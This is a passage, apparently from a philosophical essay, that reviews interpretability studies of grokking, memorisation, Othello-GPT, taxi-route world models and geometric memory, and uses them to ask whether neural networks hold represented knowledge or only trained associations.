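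| Keep only the ten directions | $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than chance without these directions. Removing everything else instead slightly improved its performance.

The researchers also removed the five waves from the network's output at different points in training. During the first 1,400 passes, the network learned the training problems without using the waves. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did increasing damage, although the intact network's performance on the training problems hardly changed. After that, the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new problems rose sharply. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the general method before this last stage as "heavily hampered" by noise from the memorised one, so the network contained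 both at once.

Suppose 100 + 20 modulo 113 was one of the training problems. The network would have answered 7 early in training because it had memorised the problem, and later because it calculated the sum. The training method and the examples were the same throughout, so we can't infer how a network produces an answer just from knowing that it was trained by gradient descent.

The training also included *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, and the networks didn't grok without this or a similar pressure towards simpler solutions. Weight decay operated during the memorising phase too, so the same training method still produced both mechanisms. Weight decay contains no information about addition, and it favoured the calculation because the calculation could be done with smaller weights.

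The example doesn't show that the network has represented knowledge of numbers, because the angle for 7 serves only one task, though it contributes to the answers to 225 problems, most of which were not in the training data. Not every network that learns modular addition does it this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that different training settings led to different circuits for the same task.

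### Two ways of learning the same fact

A similar difference appears when language models learn facts. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) examines whether a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has learned the fact or only that these words tend to appear together. The paper cites earlier findings that models sometimes name Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears so often near "Canada".

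They invented 20 pairs of facts, such as "the capital of Andoria is Copperton" and "Copperton is famous for its lion", and fine-tuned models on one of two kinds of text. The *narrative* text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The *referencing* text only implied it. With real places, for example, it would say that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and that the capital of France is green. London and Rome appear with France just as often as Paris does, so to predict the final "green", the model has to work out which city is the capital and then look up its colour.

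The researchers then tested what the models could do with the facts. These are the results for a version of Meta's LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters, in percent correct:

| Task | Narrative text | Referencing text |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question ("Which animal is Copperton famous for?") | 100 | 100 |
| The same question with a choice of answers | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reversed question ("Which city is famous for its lion?") | 52.5 | 97.5 |
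| Comparison (which of two cities' famous animals runs faster) | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Two facts combined ("Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for?") | 38.8 | 92.5 |

A user who asked only the simple question would have no reason to think the two models had learned anything different. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern and scored even lower, at 35 percent, on combining two facts after the narrative text.

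Zhang and colleagues also compared how likely the models were to name the right city after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". In models trained on the narrative text, the "not" made almost no difference (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities was 0.003 for the smaller LLaMA model). In models trained on the referencing text, the right city was much more likely without the "not" (3.4). We would expect a model that had learned only a link between the words to ignore the "not".

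The researchers reset the fine-tuned weights to their earlier values, layer by layer, to find where the models had stored what they learned. The same correct answers to simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers in models fine-tuned on the narrative text, and on the lowest third of the layers in models fine-tuned on the referencing text.

Both groups of models learned by predicting the next token, and only the text differed. This is strong evidence against inferring the mechanism from the training method, but the contrast between "co-occurrence" and "factual association" may be too sharp. The narrative-trained model answered 58 percent of the four-option multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so it had learned something it could use beyond the simple question. The referencing text also gave the other models practice in using each fact for a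 further step, and it mentioned the city before the country. Work on the reversal curse suggests that this order may explain part of their success with reversed questions. The models were also fine-tuned on only a few dozen invented facts, and the results may not carry over to facts that appear thousands of times in web training text.

The type of layer, as well as the training text, can affect whether a transformer learns associations or other mechanisms. Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2025) trained models on artificial text in which some predictions depended on both general word statistics and information from the particular passage. The feed-forward layers tended to learn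 simple associations, such as which word usually follows another, while the attention layers mainly learned to use information from the passage. Mathematical analysis pointed to noise in the gradients as a key reason. If that is right, the differences arise from gradient descent itself as it trains the two kinds of layer together.

Chen and colleagues found similar differences when they removed parts of ordinary pretrained models and tested them on simple reasoning tasks. But we can't classify an output as an association just because a feed-forward layer helped produce it, since the network that learned modular addition used its feed-forward layer to compute sines and cosines.

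### Removing memorised text from a trained model

These studies controlled what the network learned. In a finished chatbot, memorised passages and general skills are mixed in the same weights, so they are harder to tell apart. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by measuring how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights.

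If the loss bends upwards sharply when the weights change slightly in some direction, that direction has high *curvature*. When a model has memorised a passage, small changes in certain directions can spoil its recall. Different passages depend on different directions, so these directions have low curvature when averaged over many texts, while directions that matter for most texts keep their high curvature. The researchers therefore removed the parts of the weights with low average curvature from three of the 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

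Before this edit, the model could continue passages it had memorised from its training data word for word 99.9 percent of the time. Afterwards it managed 3.4 percent. Famous historical quotations fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. The model's general ability to predict text got only moderately worse. On other tasks, the damage varied widely:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
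| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

If the same kind of mechanism produced all these outputs, we wouldn't expect one edit to remove recitation and leave logical reasoning intact. The researchers discuss "Paris is the capital of France" as an in-between case, because the model has memorised a specific fact but the fact isn't tied to any one wording. They also found that accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, stayed almost the same, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent relative to its starting level.

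However, curvature measures how widely training texts use a part of the weights, not whether that part represents anything. You may need your cousin's birthday only once a year, but you still know it. A network's knowledge of an obscure fact could likewise be stored in directions that few texts use. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about why their edit harms some tasks more than others, and that the parts they removed may have included precise and sophisticated structures. The edit is better evidence that the mechanisms differ than that the fragile ones are reflexes.

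### Which information a model can use widely

Represented knowledge must be able to guide many kinds of behaviour, so it matters whether one internal state can serve several tasks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies this in Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction in the model's activations. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce the word immediately or later. "J-space" is their name for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can describe. They could then read which words were active while the model processed a prompt, or swap one for another.

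Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "spider" active in its middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, replacing the unstated middle step produced the answer that fit the replacement 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

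When the researchers swapped the middle step from "spider" to "ant", the change took effect earlier in the network than when they swapped the answer itself, by about 17 percent of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out the number of legs. If the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6", and the swap simply inserted the new answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

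Another experiment is similar to the "Paris" case. The researchers took prompts that ask for different things about France, such as its capital, language and continent, and replaced "France" with "China" in the model's activations. The same swap made the model give China's capital, language and continent. If the model had only separate links from particular phrases to particular answers, one swap would not change all three answers. The swap also keeps the model much closer to its normal operation than fixing the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum does. But across countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

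A model can use information in some tasks without drawing on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. For these two tasks, the model must therefore have used information about the passage's language that came by another route.

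The same thing happened with line lengths. When a model continued a text with lines of about 46 characters, it broke its own lines in roughly the right place, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect on where it broke them. When asked for the first letter of the number of characters, the model answered "F", and the same swap changed its answer to "S".

The researchers tested the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active directions at each position in the text, except those for words the model was about to output. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to almost zero. Accuracy barely fell on judging whether a text is positive or negative, or whether a sentence is grammatical. On maths word problems, accuracy fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate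 results from its own text.

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need the J-space "automatic", but these are not the same as reflexes. Continuing a Spanish passage takes a lot of information about Spanish, and the model may represent that information in a form that only certain tasks can use. It would then resemble the stored grammatical rules that Stich distinguished from beliefs. The automatic tasks also include some factual questions but not others. Removing the J-space barely affected scores on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, but it lowered scores on trivia questions without a choice of answers below those of the unaltered smaller model.

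The method is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, so it could easily miss a widely available state that no single token expresses. The researchers work for the company whose models they studied. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* after several rounds of exchanges with one of the researchers, and they report that the study changed partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it is not an independent replication of the experiments.

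### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four large language models, including two versions of Llama 3, do ordinary sums in a much less orderly way than the general method the small network learned for modular addition. The small network may therefore not be typical.

Researchers gave language models short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced parts of the activations with those from a different problem to see which parts affected the answer. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of the models' correct answers. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns in the numbers. For example, one became active in subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of all answers in that range.

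Several such neurons can solve the problem only by acting together. Suppose one neuron promotes results between 150 and 180, another those that end in 8, and a third those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, meets all three conditions. The researchers call such a collection a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into heuristic types like these.

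They then switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern dropped by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, and it dropped less on other problems. Each answer depends on several types of neuron, so a complete collapse would have been surprising. In one model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off just 25 neurons per layer, chosen from several types to match a particular problem, brought accuracy close to zero.

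Training also proceeded differently than in grokking. Across copies of Pythia saved between training steps 23,000 and 143,000, the heuristics built up gradually, and they already accounted for most of the model's correct answers in the earliest copy. There was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method or that a general algorithm later replaced them.

This is the best evidence here for something like the associationist picture. Each neuron links a pattern in the input to a set of likely answers, and correct arithmetic comes from adding up many such links. A model can therefore add correctly without having learned addition as a single general procedure. But the heuristics are more general than memorised answers to individual problems. A neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 responds to thousands of subtractions whose results are about the same size, even though the numbers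 in the questions differ.

Networks that seem to rely on a bag of heuristics may also be more orderly than a list of those heuristics suggests. Networks that learned multiplication modulo a prime once seemed to use a messy mixture of all the possible waves. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they looked messy only because researchers had analysed them with mathematical tools suited to addition. The pattern became simple when analysed with tools suited to multiplication. The networks turn multiplication into addition by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so $2 \times 6$ is $3^{2+3} = 3^5$, which is 5.

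Something similar could be true of ordinary sums in language models. Merullo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and Tegmark that found language models that use trigonometry to add. This is partly compatible with the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues describe, since a neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave that repeats every two steps. Nikankin and colleagues accept that earlier work had found such waves but consider them only part of the mechanism. They also acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns people can recognise, and that models which process one digit at a time might work differently.

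### Two mechanisms behind one answer

A single answer can depend on both kinds of mechanism. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and then the answer 49 became prominent in successively later layers. So the model went through the steps in the right order, and each step used the result of the one before. This doesn't show how it did the arithmetic within each step, such as adding 4 and 17. It could have used a bag of heuristics for each calculation.

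Merullo and colleagues found an example that fits this idea. They asked their edited model how many sheep three cities have in total if the first has 20, the second has four times as many as the first, and the third has twice as many as the second. The model wrote out the same steps as before the edit and correctly reached 80 and 160, but then added the three numbers and got 220 instead of 260. The edit had damaged one calculation and left the plan for solving the problem intact. One example can't establish that planning and adding are separate in general, though the edit reduced scores on arithmetic much more than scores on logic.

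The two mechanisms can also compete. In another experiment, Merullo and colleagues trained a network to name what is in a picture, but gave 10 percent of the training pictures random labels, so a photograph of a teapot might be labelled "goldfish". The network can learn such a label only by memorising that picture. After training, it gave the false label for 81.6 percent of these pictures and the true one for 10.5 percent. The researchers then removed the parts of two layers' weights that had low average curvature. After this change, the network gave the false label for only 3.5 percent of the pictures and the true one for 66.5 percent, close to its accuracy of 71.7 percent on pictures it had not been trained on.

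Every training step on that photograph had pushed the network towards "goldfish" rather than "teapot". The network had learned to recognise the teapot from other pictures, and it kept that ability after memorising the "goldfish" label. Gradient descent had produced both the ability and the memorised link, and before the edit the memorised link usually determined the output.

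## Whether networks build internal models of the world

A single stored fact is hard to tell from a link between two words, because either can produce the answer "Paris" when a network is asked for the capital of France. A model of a whole domain should be easier to recognise. A street map has thousands of parts whose arrangement has to match the streets, and someone with the map can work out routes they have never been shown. If gradient descent produces structures like this in a network, some of its outputs depend on more than links between stimulus and response.

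### Correspondence and use

A world model is an internal structure whose parts and relations correspond to those of some domain, and which a system uses to produce behaviour related to that domain. Philosophers call the first half of this definition *structural correspondence*. The corresponding relations needn't be of the same kind. In a thermometer, a higher column of mercury corresponds to a higher temperature, and in a network, the distance between two patterns of activation might correspond to the similarity between two colours.

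Correspondences are easy to find, and many explain nothing. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows an example from Shea. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour. With enough neurons, we could match some to the objects in a room so that darker neurons go with heavier objects. But no process in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so these colours don't represent weight.

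Williams therefore also requires that the system use the internal relations and that its success depend on how closely they match the domain. This rules out coincidental matches. If distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain happened to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, the match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

A probe tests only for correspondence, so researchers need causal interventions to test for use.

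### Reading and editing a board inside a network

The debate about world models in transformers began largely with Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change the colour of several discs, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

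Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello using only lists of moves. It had 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill. The researchers did not give it the board, the rules, or the fact that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

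Before training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 93.29 percent of the time. This fell to 5.17 percent after training on the championship games and 0.01 percent after training on the random ones. To check whether the network had just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's top-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02 percent of the time on games that were not in its training data.

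The researchers then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that only takes weighted sums of the activations got at least 20 percent of the squares wrong, while a probe with a hidden layer got 1.7 percent wrong. A powerful probe could in principle work out the board itself from a record of the moves, but the same kind of probe got more than 25 percent wrong on a network with random weights. The trained network must therefore have done most of the computation needed to work out the board.

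To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers edited it. Suppose the probe reports a white disc on E6. They calculated which small change to the activations $x$ would make the probe report a black disc instead, and repeated the step

$$x' = x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

where $L$ measures how far the probe's report is from the desired board and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent again, but applied to activations, with the weights unchanged. They made the edit in several successive layers, because a later layer could otherwise restore the old position from information that they had not touched. The list of moves in the input also stayed the same.

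If the network uses its internal board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that, judged against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.72 errors without an edit and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' edit. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach.

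Nanda and colleagues also found why the simple probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. Simple probes trained with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" got up to 99.6 percent of the squares right. The researchers could then change a square by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer, which brought the errors down to 0.10, or 0.02 when they removed a disc instead of changing its colour. A simpler probe is less likely to be computing the board itself.

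The internal board doesn't explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may be enough by then, because few squares remain empty and most of them are legal moves. Yet editing the board in these late positions still changed the predictions as expected, so the network seems to use the shortcuts alongside the board.

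In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They trained the models on Othello moves and, without supervision, matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 percent accuracy. The board features were also very similar across models. This is evidence that the correspondence doesn't depend on one unusual network, though matching features to a board doesn't test whether the models use those features.

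### Good directions from a bad map

A network with no model of its domain can still make legal moves most of the time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into any of seven columns that isn't full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

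Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole sequences of moves. If two different sequences lead to the same position, the same continuations are legal after both, and a model of the game should accept the same continuations after both. They call this *compression*. If two sequences lead to different positions, some continuation is legal after one but not the other, and the model should accept it only after the sequence that makes it legal.

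To apply these tests, they trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each trip consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast", on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with varying travel costs (as if traffic had changed), and another from random walks. The researchers also introduced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones. These are the results in percent:

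| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Valid trips without detours | Valid trips with a detour at 1% of turns | Valid trips with a detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 99 | 69 | 0 |
| Shortest, varying costs | 100 | 92 | 5 | 96 | 52 | 0 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 99 | 74 |

The first network found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of starting point and destination, but changing one turn in a hundred made it fail on almost a third of its trips. Someone who used it only for ordinary trips would probably conclude that it had learned the map.

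Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even the map from the network trained on random walks contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the map was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the networks had incoherent world models, not just scattered mistakes.

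They found a similar contrast in Othello. The network trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings alike when both led to the same position, and it broke down when the researchers forced unusual moves. The network trained on random games did well on both tests. Nanda and colleagues edited the internal board of this same network, so both lines of evidence support the same conclusion about it.

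### A good map and a lost position

A driver with a perfect map may still try to turn into a street that isn't there if she is wrong about which corner she has reached. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the random-walk network makes illegal turns for the same reason.

For each intersection, researchers averaged the network's activations over many taxi trips that passed through it, then subtracted the overall average to get a direction in the activations. For 99.6 percent of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's current position at least 90 percent of the time.

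The researchers then tested whether the network uses the map by making an edit they call teleportation. Suppose a taxi is at intersection X, one turn south of its destination. The researchers subtract the direction for X and add the direction for T, an intersection one turn west of the destination. A network that uses the map should now output "east" instead of "north". In 200 such cases, the network chose the right turn for the new position 93 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when the researchers used directions for random intersections and 0 percent without an edit.

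A separate structure, called a goal compass, encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When it was removed, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

The intersections share a limited number of dimensions, so their directions overlap. Late in a long trip that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the direction for another intersection can become more active. The network then favours turns that are legal at that other intersection. This was very rare in training but much more common in Vafa and colleagues' tests. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

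When the researchers strengthened the signal for the true position after every turn, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. Success on trips with detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 percent, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support their diagnosis. But more than a quarter of the trips with detours still failed, so a good internal map doesn't guarantee that a network can use it reliably.

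The other two networks had no comparable map. In the one trained on shortest routes with varying costs, the researchers could identify only 17.1 percent of intersections with the same accuracy, although it had a working compass. It had the same architecture and training method as the random-walk network, but the random walks supplied almost three times as much data, which may explain part of the difference. A network trained only on efficient routes also gets little practice in recovering from a bad turn, so a detailed map is less useful to it.

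### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also learn a regularity without learning what explains it. The astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived such orbits from a force between any two bodies,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that predicts a planet's next position might have learned something like either account.

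Vafa, Chang and colleagues developed a test for whether a network has an internal model of the world in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on planetary orbits, which it learned to predict very well. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples to output the force on the planet at each point. A network that already represented Newtonian mechanics should need only a few such examples to produce forces that follow Newton's law. But when the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the transformer's answers, they got a nonsensical law.

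*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) recounts that gravitational forces failed to emerge even in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens. The paper connects what such networks learn to their *inductive biases*, which are tendencies to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the data.

This result confirms Rothschild's warning that good data don't reliably lead to the laws behind them. But it doesn't show that the predictions are reflexes. Kepler had no law of gravity, but he still represented planetary orbits in a way that could be right or wrong. The network might likewise represent the shape of an orbit, or it might fit many short stretches of orbit separately. The test with forces doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

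### A global layout from local associations

The uniform-training argument would be more plausible if training on associations could only produce stored associations. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training networks on pairs of items.

A circular metro line with six stations illustrates the two ways in which a network might store such pairs. Suppose training tells it only which stations are neighbours. In an *associative* memory, each station $u$ gets an arbitrary vector $\Phi(u)$, and a table of weights $W$ records the pairs:

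$$\text{score}(u,v) = \Phi(u)^{T}\, W\, \Phi(v)$$

The score is high if the two stations were a pair in training and about zero otherwise. In a *geometric* memory, there is no separate table, and the vectors themselves carry the information:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = \Phi(u)^{T}\,\Phi(v)$$

This score increases as the two vectors point in more similar directions. If the network places the six stations at equal angles around a circle, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

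| Distance between stations | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| One stop | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two stops | 0 | −0.5 |
| Three stops | 0 | −1 |

Both memories separate pairs of neighbours from other pairs, so both fit the training data. But only the geometric memory also orders the other pairs by distance, even though no training example contained those distances.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this kind of geometry in transformers and in other types of network. They also gave networks a task that should be very hard to do with a lookup table. The task resembles finding routes on a transit map where many separate lines run outwards from a hub, each with the same number of stops. The network memorises all pairs of neighbouring stops and is trained on complete routes from the hub to some of the terminuses. It then has to give the complete route to one of the other terminuses.

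The first step is the hard one, because the network must choose among all the lines at the hub. A network using a lookup table would have to trace the line back from the terminus stop by stop before outputting anything, and training gives no feedback on these hidden steps. The researchers argue that this should get exponentially harder to learn as the line gets longer. Yet the networks succeeded even on very large maps. If stops on the same line have similar vectors, the network only has to pick the neighbour of the hub that best matches the terminus.

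Neither compactness nor the demands of the task explain the geometry, since a geometric memory isn't always the more compact one and the geometry appeared even when training included no complete routes. In a simpler type of network, the researchers traced it to a tendency that arises when training minimises the usual loss. They leave open whether the same explanation holds for transformers.

The network in the route-finding task uses its geometry to select a line to a particular terminus, and whether it selects correctly depends on how well that geometry matches the map. This meets the requirements of structural correspondence plus use. An associationist could reply that the geometry is only a web of associations of different strengths, since thinking of one station may bring its neighbour to mind, and then the neighbour's neighbour. That describes the scores in the table quite well, but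 it leaves out how the network uses the geometry.

Geometric memory retrieves individual facts less precisely and may produce connections that don't exist. Its clear successes come from artificial maps, while results on similar reasoning in ordinary language are mixed.

### Whether text is enough to represent the world

The rules of Othello and a list of moves determine the whole position, so Othello-GPT's input contains full information about the board. A language model's input, by contrast, contains words such as "France" but not the things they refer to. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that such a model can't connect words to things. They imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replies in place of one of the islanders. The octopus can send plausible messages about coconuts, but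 it has never encountered one and can't link the signal to the fruit.

Structural correspondence seems to let a network model a domain without direct contact with it. Williams reviews evidence that language models' activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities between colours, and that activations for places and events reflect their locations and dates. But these matches may be a by-product of how people write. People use "turquoise" and "teal" in similar contexts because the colours look similar. A network that tracked only how these words are used would therefore also match the similarity between the colours, without using that match for anything.

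In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick supplied some evidence about whether language models use the relations they represent internally. When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector to the activations that changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing China, the output tended towards "Beijing". The addition had no effect in 37 percent of cases, but the experiment suggests that the relation between a country's vector and its capital's vector can influence the model's answer.

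It doesn't show whether the relation concerns countries or only their names. Williams thinks this depends partly on what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, the answer "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but still correct as a prediction of what people write. Williams looks at training to settle which standard applies and, like Mollo and Millière, thinks truth becomes the standard through training on human preferences.

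A model trained only on next-token prediction could still represent the world as a means of predicting text. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start with the real capitals and then alter them. Williams proposes a test for cases where facts and word statistics differ. For example, "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could shift a model's activations towards the actual pairs of countries and capitals, or towards the most common pairs of words, and see which change improves its performance more.

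In the closest existing study that Williams discusses, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) moved models' activations away from a city's true coordinates. The models then became worse at naming the city's country. But the researchers made no comparison with word statistics, and they judged models trained only to predict text by whether their answers were true. Williams therefore concludes only that text-trained models might represent the world beyond text.

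A network that models only language may still have more than reflexes. If it has a structured model of how people use the word "turquoise", that model can be right or wrong about the usage and can guide many outputs, even though it represents language use rather than colours. It is unclear what the states of Bender and Koller's octopus are about, but its replies need not be reflexes.

### Models that have lost their sources

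A network could represent the world accurately and still have no record of the evidence. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, accepts that language models have a rich internal organisation. He compares calling them pattern matchers to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", because both descriptions mention what shaped the system but omit the structure that resulted. He objects, however, that training compresses text by keeping recurring patterns and losing what he calls *indexical* relations, the ties between a particular statement and the evidence for it.

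Suppose the fact that Paris is the capital of France appears in an atlas, a school essay and a joke in the training text. The trained network may output the fact reliably without any way to trace it back to the atlas. It can also write a correctly formatted academic footnote, although the cited work played no part in producing the claim. Kelly concludes that such outputs have the form of knowledge claims but lack the relation to evidence that would make them accountable, and that better prediction alone can't supply that relation.

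Most people can't remember where they learned the capital of France either, and we still say they know it. Kelly could answer that people can answer for their beliefs in other ways, for example by checking an atlas and giving up the belief if the atlas shows otherwise. Training also doesn't erase all information about where a claim came from. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment with two news sources, the models favored the source that had been right before, so they had kept some information about reliability, though not the evidence behind any particular report.

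The objection is stronger against knowledge in the philosophers' strict sense, which requires good support, than against represented knowledge, which doesn't. If you find an unsigned map in the street, you don't know who drew it or how carefully, so you would be unwise to trust it on a mountain. The map can still be right or wrong, and it can guide you to the station if it is right.

### What a partial model does to the argument

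According to the uniform-training argument, a network's output is a response that training has linked to its input. The edited boards in Othello-GPT are hard to describe this way, because the input stayed the same while the predictions changed to fit a position that no legal game can produce. Training can't have linked that position to those moves, because the position never occurred. Even if training formed every link in the mechanism, the mechanism as a whole is not a reflex.

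The taxi network's errors support the same conclusion. When the direction for the wrong intersection becomes dominant, the network outputs a turn that would be legal there. To explain that particular mistake, we have to mention which intersection the internal state stands for. Strengthening the signal for the true intersection makes such mistakes rarer, as we would expect if the network had misrepresented its position.

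Othello-GPT uses its internal model of the board only to name legal moves, and the taxi network can only give directions. In this respect, their internal models resemble the isolated grammatical rules that Stich separated from beliefs. Both networks show that gradient descent can produce structured representations, but a system that can do more with such representations would be a clearer case of knowledge.

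One output that depends on an internal world model is enough to refute the claim that no output does, even if the model has gaps. But because world models can be incomplete, we can't infer from one such output that the next depends on a model too. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanisms carry out a given task instead of ranking language models as a whole. For example, two taxi networks may output the same correct turn at a familiar corner even though only one has a detailed internal map. We may have to force a detour or edit their activations to find out which one has it.

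## What human and animal learning shows about the distinction

Training shapes people as well as networks. Rewards, punishments and failed predictions influence much of what we do, yet psychologists still distinguish someone who takes the usual road to work out of habit from someone who takes it because she knows it is the quickest today. The *parity argument* uses this fact against the uniform-training argument:

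1. Conditioning and prediction errors shape human behaviour too.
2. Experiments can still separate habit from knowledge in human behaviour.

*So shaping by training does not by itself abolish the distinction.*

The conclusion leaves open whether any network has knowledge. It only removes one reason for thinking that none could.

Some of the evidence for premise 1 concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018) describes the standard theory, in which a burst of dopamine signals that a reward was better than expected and strengthens the connections behind the action that led to the reward. This is close to Thorndike's Law of Effect, with the error term of the Rescorla-Wagner rule added.

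### Learning a maze without a reward

The classic evidence that animals learn more than rewarded responses comes from Tolman, who thought that rats build mental maps. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik published an experiment in which rats ran once a day through a maze with many blind alleys. One group always found food at the end, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and kept entering many blind alleys. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. By the next day, it made about as few errors as the group that had always found food.

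According to Thorndike's theory, food strengthens the turns that come before it, but one meal could hardly have strengthened the right turn at every junction so much. The rats had apparently learned the layout during the days without food and began to use it when they had a reason to. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

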